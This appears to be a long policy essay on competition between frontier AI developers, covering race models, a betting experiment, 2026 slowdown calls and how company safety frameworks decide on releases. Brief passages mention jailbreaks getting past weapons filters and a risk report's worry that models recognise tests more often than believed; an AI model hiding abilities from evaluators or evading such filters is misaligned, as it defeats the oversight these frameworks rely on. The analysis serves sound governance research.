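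Competition doesn't make it worthwhile to release an obviously dangerous model. Suppose that the risk is 90 per cent if one company races and 92 per cent if both do, with the cost back at 1,000. Joining the race still adds 20 to the expected cost, but the chance of the prize is now worth only 4, because there would probably be no market left to win. A selfish company would therefore hold back even if its rival did not. A company that hadn't recognised the danger would consider only the prize, and so would race.

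The example also assumes that a rival's catastrophe harms a company as much as its own would. That is true of human extinction, and nearly true if governments would respond to a disaster by shutting down the whole industry, but it is false for most smaller disasters. After a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage, the courts would ruin the responsible developer, and its rivals might gain its customers.

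Suppose a company loses 1,000 from a catastrophe it causes but only 200 from one its rival causes. Holding back while the rival races now brings an expected loss of 20. If both race and are equally likely to cause the disaster, each expects 44 − 0.06 × 1,000 − 0.06 × 200 = −28. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does. *Strategic Preemption* likewise finds that liability can deter unsafe deployment if lawmakers design it well. So the argument that a company would be harmed even if it held back is strongest for the very worst disasters, for which it is also true that no court could make anyone pay.

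### More firms, more speed

Economists published several race models in 2026 that relax some of these assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

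When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and a catastrophe becomes more likely. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when it has few competitors, but above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that firms outside the race are "affected anyway" by a catastrophe, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

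The same cutoff matters for policies that limit resources such as computer chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on which side of the cutoff the industry is on. With only a few firms, some of the extra resources may go into safety.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the risk to everyone depends only on the least restricted version. A player that is more careful than its rivals gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by the one that most wants to win.

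However, a third or fourth competitor can make this group more careful. The gain from being slightly more reckless is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two rivals are the worst case. Both models imply that a single developer would be safer than two, but their results differ for more than two, so it would be rash to base a policy on either.

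### When would rivals slow down by themselves?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

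Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits at full speed, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster and compare it with two cutoffs,

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

The firms race below the first cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, they may either race or pace themselves by staying level with safety research. Above the second, pacing is stable, unlike permanent racing.

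Suppose that *α* is 30 per cent a year, *β* is 20 per cent and safety research moves at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 15 per cent a year. Two firms facing a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing everything would race. At 10 per cent they could either race or pace themselves, as in the middle of the earlier example. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the shared risk has to be alarmingly high before it restrains companies that think only of profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to society.

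In the middle range, a firm can keep its rival to a slow pace by threatening to race forever if the rival speeds up. The threat works only if the firm can notice in time. When firms keep new models internal before deploying them, one can build a lead before the other can respond, and if the delay is too long, the threat no longer keeps both firms slow. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company officially announced it, so a rival relying on Anthropic's restraint would have found out six weeks late.

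Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety research is already far behind, the leader races on, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while still being exposed to danger.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate how much competition speeds up the companies. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

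When labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may delay the finish by 12 months at most | 30 months | 47% |
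| Three labs, with no reward for finishing first | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

We can see where the difference comes from by asking what would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. The labs as a group should accept it if it reduces the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.25 percentage points, which is what a month's wait costs them in discounted profits. A lab that decides for itself demands a reduction of

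*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the advantage from arriving a month earlier and *π* the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term is three times as large as it is for the group because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The second term, which makes up most of the total, reflects a slower lab's lower chance of winning.

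Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs in the model would behave as they do in the scenario. Because Gan put the 18 months in, the model is not evidence that a race would take that long. We can use it to work out how much slower the labs would go if they acted together, assuming the scenario is right. When Gan assumed a takeoff shorter than about 13 months or a risk below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest would fit.

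The payoffs also leave out what customers pay during the takeoff, which partly explains why the common rule is so extreme. For almost six years, labs following it would spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on improving their models. A company with Anthropic's computing bills would find it hard to agree to that.

The model's comparisons are more useful than its totals. If one lab alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gains much less safety than if every lab followed the same rule. Forcing every lab to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 lowers the risk of racing from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the labs respond by putting more into speed, which cancels part of the benefit. For a similar reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but not pace, to leave the race as fast as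 before.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their discoveries at once, because none could get ahead. But the catastrophe Gan considers is a loss of control over AI. Publication would not stop criminals from misusing the discoveries, and could help them do so.

### Playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave this way. People recruited online played in pairs as companies developing a technology, and the study analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the race.

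The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. But anyone who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group.

In the group with a 90 per cent risk of losing their earnings, a pair of players would do far better if both chose safe development. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose it would each finish with 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe development would each earn 68 units but have a one in ten chance of keeping them, for an average of 6.8. Even in this group, people often chose unsafe development.

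Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns afterwards, they found that players responded mostly to each other. If a player had just chosen safe development and the pair were level, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen unsafe development.

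Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, being a step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of an unsafe choice.

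Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less reckless people would have been without one. A player who always played safe could not suffer a setback, whatever the opponent did, so players couldn't justify taking risks by reasoning that they would be harmed anyway. That makes the frequent unsafe play more striking, though people playing for small sums on a website may be more willing to gamble than executives who could lose their company.

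### What developers did in the autumn of 2026

In August 2026 several frontier developers were holding back models or pausing training. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours.

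Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed defining the limit by measuring models' general ability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better, and developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI gave figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. (Perplexity in the textbook sense can't fall below 1, so these are probably a related measure.)

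Pachocki didn't name a first limit, and no developer has committed to one. Developers would also have to trust each other's figures, which probably requires outside auditors. He concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could respect the limit and keep racing by improving those techniques.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that he suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and wanted regulators to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. He argued that only a law would make every company comply. The same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

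These calls fit the race models well. A company in the worked example would ask for a rule that binds its rival and keep racing until it got one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This may be hypocritical, but a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down could do the same if it didn't trust the others. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, companies may support common rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to cut safety, so they needn't be public-spirited to support them.

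But the calls could have other motives too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can afford the fixed costs of complying and small companies can't. That worry is reasonable for audits and mandatory assessments, but less so for a cap on ability, which would stop the leaders first and let everyone behind them catch up. A cap would therefore be a poor way for the leaders to protect their position, though it would save them some money on training.

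A company's actions when nobody else has agreed to slow down are better evidence than what it asks for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security. It did this without waiting for a law or a promise from OpenAI. The simple example predicts that a company won't hold back alone against a racing rival, so either Anthropic cares about more than its own payoff, or it thought it would lose little by waiting six weeks. It also continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time.

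### Racing to develop a model without rushing to release it

A company can hurry to develop a powerful model and then be slow to release it. In Gan's race model, labs compete to finish development, and almost nothing in it deals with when they release the result to customers. If a company's best AI model helps it build the next one, the company might even prefer to keep that model to itself. The race models therefore give better support to the claim that competition speeds up development than to the claim that it makes companies release dangerous models.

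*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two firms that each have a model that may be unsafe. Each can release its model now, or test it further and perhaps release it later. The first to release gets a larger market share, which can lead both to release too early, even when they would jointly earn more by waiting. This happens more easily when the models rely on similar technology, because they are then more likely to both be safe, and the advantage of releasing first is greatest when both are safe.

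A firm whose technology is similar to its rival's also has a reason to wait. If the rival releases first and nothing goes wrong, the firm learns that its own model is probably safe too, without having risked anything. When tests are not very informative, both may wait for the other to go first. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance that a model is unsafe rises from a low level, firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and finally to not releasing at all.

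The waiting argument holds only if a release soon reveals whether the model is safe and the firm can withdraw it without further harm. A hosted chatbot that flatters people may roughly meet both conditions. But a firm can't withdraw published weights, and it could learn nothing from watching its rival if the danger is a pathogen that takes someone two years to make.

The decision also depends on how much a company loses by being late. Gan's figures imply that a lab seven weeks behind two level rivals has about a 31 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if it had kept up. OpenAI went about seven weeks without a new flagship after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Even in a model built to produce a fierce race, a short delay only slightly reduces a lab's chance of winning. Companies may overestimate the loss because they see a rival's launch on the day it happens, while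 the accidents prevented by another month's testing usually go unnoticed.

### Customers who prefer the careful company

In most race models, the faster firm wins whether or not customers think it is safe. Zuckerberg argued that customers care about safety, so a developer that neglects it falls behind. If he is right, careful companies get some of the rewards of the race.

A small change to the worked example changes its result. Suppose a company that holds back while its rival races attracts cautious customers worth 30, whom a racing company could never have won. It keeps that money if there is no catastrophe, so holding back is now worth 0.9 × 30 − 100 = −73. That is slightly better than the −76 from racing, so the company holds back whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way and also holds back.

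Whether customers will pay for a safer model depends on the danger. Businesses have good reason to pay for a model that stays within its instructions, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help terrorists. Competition for customers can therefore make models more reliable without making them less useful to someone who wants to hurt strangers.

### "If we don't, they will"

Executives who say that a rival will release a dangerous model anyway are making a prediction that may be wrong. Polborn describes how the American physicist Arthur Compton learned in 1942 that an atomic explosion might conceivably set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton first thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later agreed to go on if the chance of this was below about three in a million, a figure that Polborn thinks nobody could have calculated reliably.

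Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but in 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one. According to its armaments minister, Albert Speer, this was partly because Hitler was uneasy about an uncontrolled chain reaction. The Americans didn't find out until late 1944. They tested their bomb the following July, two months after Germany surrendered.

People who want to go ahead also have a motive to believe the prediction that a rival will race, so they may accept it too easily. Believing it can also cause the race. In the example, two companies that each think there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will race will both race, and each will conclude that it was right to be suspicious. A clause in a safety framework that lets a company relax its safeguards when rivals lack them could have the same effect.

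Sometimes a company is right that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. Meta has publicly rejected an industry-wide slowdown, and developers of open models are only a few months behind the leaders. But the rival's release would usually come later. If a model would create a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe for each year it was available, and a rival would release something equivalent in three months, releasing now would still add about 1 percentage point to the risk. For a company worth $800 billion that would have to pay for its own catastrophe, this is an expected loss of $8 billion, to set against whatever it can earn from being first for three months. The public also loses three months in which software makers could have repaired flaws before attackers had the model.

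## If companies follow their own interest, why would they need a safety framework?

A developer that expects pressure from rivals can decide in advance what it will do about a dangerous model, and publish the decision in a safety framework, which ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but each company still writes its own and can change it.

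A sceptic can object that a safety framework is useless. If releasing a dangerous model would cost the company more than it earned, the company will hold the model back even without a framework. If the release would earn more, the company will change the framework or ignore it.

A safety framework might help even a selfish company, because thousands of people have to find out what a model can do, and they may need months to build safeguards. Similarly, people in an office block hold fire drills even though they all want to survive a fire.

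### What the first frameworks were for

Holden Karnofsky worked with the research organisation METR in 2023 to develop the idea of these policies, and later led Anthropic's work on its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published the day Anthropic rewrote that policy, Karnofsky (2026) explains that he originally hoped companies would work hard to have safeguards ready once they had said publicly that a certain ability called for them, because it would be embarrassing not to. He also hoped that regulators could later adopt practices companies had already tried, and that companies and governments might come to agree on which abilities were dangerous.

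Karnofsky says a voluntary pause with no regulation behind it was never a main aim. METR's original proposal let a company carry on if less careful rivals were pressing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who ran a large part of its model training, made a more commercial case in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Under the policy, a missing safeguard could hold up a product, so the safety teams faced the same pressure as the product teams. Joseph liked that the test was "Did we succeed?" rather than how much the company had spent. He said someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when models would reach the next danger level, because that was their deadline.

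Neither man assumes that the company will act against its own interest, so the sceptic hasn't yet refuted them.

### Looking for the danger in time

A selfish company should be willing to pay a lot to learn whether its model is dangerous. Take a company worth $800 billion that could earn $20 billion from a release, and suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has an ability that would ruin the company. If it releases the model untested, it gains

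20 − 0.02 × 800 = $4 billion

on average. If a perfect test told it when to hold back, it would gain 0.98 × 20 = $19.6 billion. The test is therefore worth $15.6 billion to a company that cares only about money.

Even a company that would run the test without a policy benefits from having one, because somebody has to prepare the test long before the result matters. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had to invent its tests for Claude 3, released in 2024, and run them partway through training, so it planned the training around them. It also needed its best researchers to try to draw dangerous abilities out of the model, because a half-hearted attempt makes a model look safe. Those researchers always have other work, so a manager can get their time more easily if the whole company has agreed to the tests well in advance.

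People also find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will inconvenience. Joseph pointed out that many people doubt AI will ever be able to cause a catastrophe. They can still accept a rule that requires precautions only if tests reveal a particular ability, because they expect the precautions will never be required.

The tests have to give a warning early enough for the company to act on it. Joseph called the abilities that Anthropic feared red lines, and the weaker abilities that its tests looked for yellow lines. He said it would be "really scary" if a model could get from one to the other in a week of training. Anthropic's 2023 policy asked for a gap of six times in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. To see how long that lasts, suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example that Anthropic uses in its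 current policy. The warning then comes

log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years

ahead, or just under ten months. If progress doubled in speed, so that effective compute grew 81-fold a year, the company would have about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed gap in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large the gap should be.

Companies can also change the standards they set in advance when they are about to have to meet them. Anthropic called its second set of protections against catastrophic misuse AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied these protections, Anthropic dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Until then, the requirement had excluded only insiders working for a hostile state. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many people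 using a jailbreak than from a theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

That may well be right, but Anthropic had more than a year and a half to notice it and did so just before the deadline. The published standard did not stop the company from changing its position, but it let everyone else see the change and ask why.

### Starting on the safeguards early

Suppose that safeguards which would remove a danger take nine months to build, and each month of delay costs the company $2 billion. If the company starts building them only when a finished model turns out to be dangerous, the delay costs $18 billion. If it starts six months earlier, the delay costs $6 billion.

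A company worth $800 billion will wait when its expected loss from releasing at once is larger than the cost of waiting. In the late case, the chance of ruin has to be above 18/800, or 2.25 per cent, and in the early case above 6/800, or 0.75 per cent. The company is just as selfish in both cases and nobody has bound it to anything, but if it began early, it will also wait when the risk is between 0.75 and 2.25 per cent.

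There is some evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Karnofsky believes the policy made the company better at resisting jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. The policy also created a demand for filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, which is largely why Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers.

Inventing the filters was only part of the work. Other teams had to build them into the product, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the partners who sell Anthropic's models to use them too. Most of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, but they could see from the policy that the company had already decided the filters were necessary.

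Karnofsky works for Anthropic and designed the policy's replacement, so he isn't neutral, but he doesn't claim a clear success. He isn't sure the filters deserved so much effort. A critic commenting on his post guesses that anyone can still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly hinder a group serious about making a weapon. The critic admits to thinking about it for only about five hours. Even if the guess is right, needing ten hours would stop some people who act on impulse.

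Karnofsky thinks the policy's effect on computer security was more mixed. Staff put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave the company's computers, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model. He worries that they neglected duller precautions that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack.

### Giving people a standard to cite

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an early LessWrong debate about these policies, one participant complained that Anthropic's policy would not really constrain the company because it left the most important decisions for later. The other agreed that much was missing but thought a written policy would make it easier for employees to object or blow the whistle. Outsiders could also argue that the policy was inadequate, which is hard to do while a company's plans are vague.

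Karnofsky gives an example from inside Anthropic, which published a report in 2025 explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. When somebody later proposed weakening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This gave people a reason to drop changes they would have been embarrassed to defend, though it didn't forbid them.

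How much can embarrassment do? Let *K* be what a company loses by openly breaking or weakening its policy, through lost trust, resignations and awkward questions. A company worth *A*, with *G* to gain, now releases a model only if the chance of ruin *p* satisfies

*p* < (*G* − *K*) / *A*.

With *A* at $800 billion and *G* at $20 billion, a *K* of $2 billion lowers the highest risk the company will accept only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.25 per cent. But suppose the policy requires a filter that costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points. The filter saves the company only $0.8 billion on average, so without the policy the company would not buy it. Breaking the policy would cost $2 billion, so the company buys the filter.

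We should therefore expect a published policy to be much better at getting a company to adopt affordable safeguards than at getting it to give up a valuable release. Anthropic's experience roughly fits this pattern.

### How one framework reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

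Anthropic doesn't fix the tests or the pass marks in advance. According to Joseph, it tested Claude 3 by asking the model multiple-choice questions about biology and by comparing people who had Claude with people who had only a search engine. The testers want to know what the model could do if it were willing to help, because anyone who stole it could train away its refusals.

Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These safeguards include the filters, exemptions for users it has checked, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and protection against theft.

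Anthropic explains its judgment in a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Afterwards, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic can release a new model before the next report, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.

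The main exception concerns other companies. Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world and still go ahead, partly because its own model adds little to the danger. It must then describe its rivals' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

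The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release usually include the person responsible for the company's revenue. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed a different threshold, for automated AI research, and the company has removed important information from the public report. The Trust can request a review in other cases, and Anthropic says it wants reviews to become normal practice.

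A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. In July 2026 it clarified that AI tools which only keep progress steady don't count. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. By Anthropic's definition the tools have doubled the speed of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that this trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. A critic could object that such a company already relies on its models for half its progress.

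Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this change and several others, including a new threshold for novel weapons. The report's argument is a chain of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report then lists ways the claims could be wrong, such as the models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute a particular step in this argument, which they couldn't do if the company only said that a model was safe.

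### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, still describes the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have at each threshold. But Anthropic now writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A separate column lists what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do.

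Anthropic's stated reason is competition. If a careful developer paused and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for a year, gives reasons more to do with how the old policy worked. People understood it to require Anthropic to protect its next level of models from hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of developing such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in time without a pause that might last years. He cites the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the strongest level of security was not currently possible for anyone.

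Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, but the standard for the next level did not motivate them because nobody could meet it. They could only try ideas that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who runs faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, because finding otherwise would have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that a company that faces serious consequences for admitting a danger has a reason not to admit it, so the public may get a misleading picture of the risk.

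Karnofsky argues that a company can spend a long time unable to show whether its models' risk is high or low. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models' weapons risk was low, so it turned on the ASL-3 protections. More than nine months later, after a lot of research that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company pauses alone in this situation, he thinks, governments will treat the pause as a false alarm while rivals see it as an opportunity.

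This is a strong argument against expecting one company's pause to make the others stop, but a weaker one about what that company should do with its own model. A developer that can't show its model is safe may be imposing a 2 per cent risk of disaster on everybody, and the public would want it to wait whether or not other companies did.

The critics mostly argue that Anthropic broke a promise. One wrote under Karnofsky's post that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to break them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another said people had chosen careers because of the promise. A third commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Others pointed to money, noting that Dario Amodei was about to become a billionaire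 and that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had said it might do so if its rivals made no similar promises. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaint about broken promises but had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. The old document did allow revision, but if many employees understood it as a firm promise and told others so, the company benefited from a belief that it later called a misunderstanding. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

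The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that companies can't develop AI safely, claimed he had been right to call the policy empty. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand.

The sceptic's objection has held up well on the promise to pause. Such a promise matters only when a company would rather not keep it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it expected to be in that position. However, Anthropic later withheld Claude Mythos Preview and, that autumn, delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, although no promise or policy required it to do either. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that the company will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.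 Anthropic has therefore shown some restraint without the promise, though neither decision has set it back nearly as much as a pause of several years would.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it thinks are ambitious but achievable. One was to become better at finding jailbreaks for its weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system. Because Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, this is modest evidence that staff will work towards a public target even if missing it would not stop a release.

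### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under this clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

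There is a reasonable case for this. If criminals can already get a weapon recipe from a careless company, a second company prevents less harm by refusing to provide it. Its filters still annoy honest customers, some of whom may move to the careless company.

But several companies can use the same reasoning. Suppose a careless developer's model creates a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, and four other companies each relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point. Each can say it added only a quarter as much risk as the first developer, but the total has doubled to 4 per cent. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. The duty to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it.

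Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, tighten in response to what rivals do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match them, and to delay until it can. If it is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay until it has a strong case for safety, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

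A promise to be careful if everyone else is could help companies out of the kind of race in which each would hold back if it trusted the others. But Anthropic's version depends on all its rivals. If it has four, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of having good enough safeguards, the chance that all four do is

0.9^4 ≈ 66 per cent.

A third of the time, one careless developer would release Anthropic from its promise, and might also let OpenAI relax its safeguards. Even if all four developers were careful, Anthropic would need strong evidence of it. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well rivals protect their models, or even how capable those models are while rivals use them only internally. He sees these commitments as a signal of the company's intentions and doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

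In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short article written by AI. This doesn't necessarily mean the company has slowed down. Even if a model can automate AI research, the current policy requires Anthropic to delay only if the company is clearly ahead or all its competitors are demonstrably careful.

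Frameworks do more to spread particular practices. Once one company filters weapons requests and stays in business, its rivals can't easily claim that nobody can. Karnofsky used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies. He now thinks they are more likely to copy visible work, such as a good risk report, and that lawmakers much prefer to require what some developers already do. In his view, no law had come close to requiring a pause by early 2026.

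### A framework as evidence in court

A framework could also affect what a company owes after an accident. Victims who sue for negligence can use common industry practice as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. If most frontier developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons and one does not, that developer will have difficulty arguing that it took reasonable care.

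A company can follow common practice in its industry and still be found negligent. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled in a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers therefore can't protect themselves from lawsuits by all publishing equally weak frameworks.

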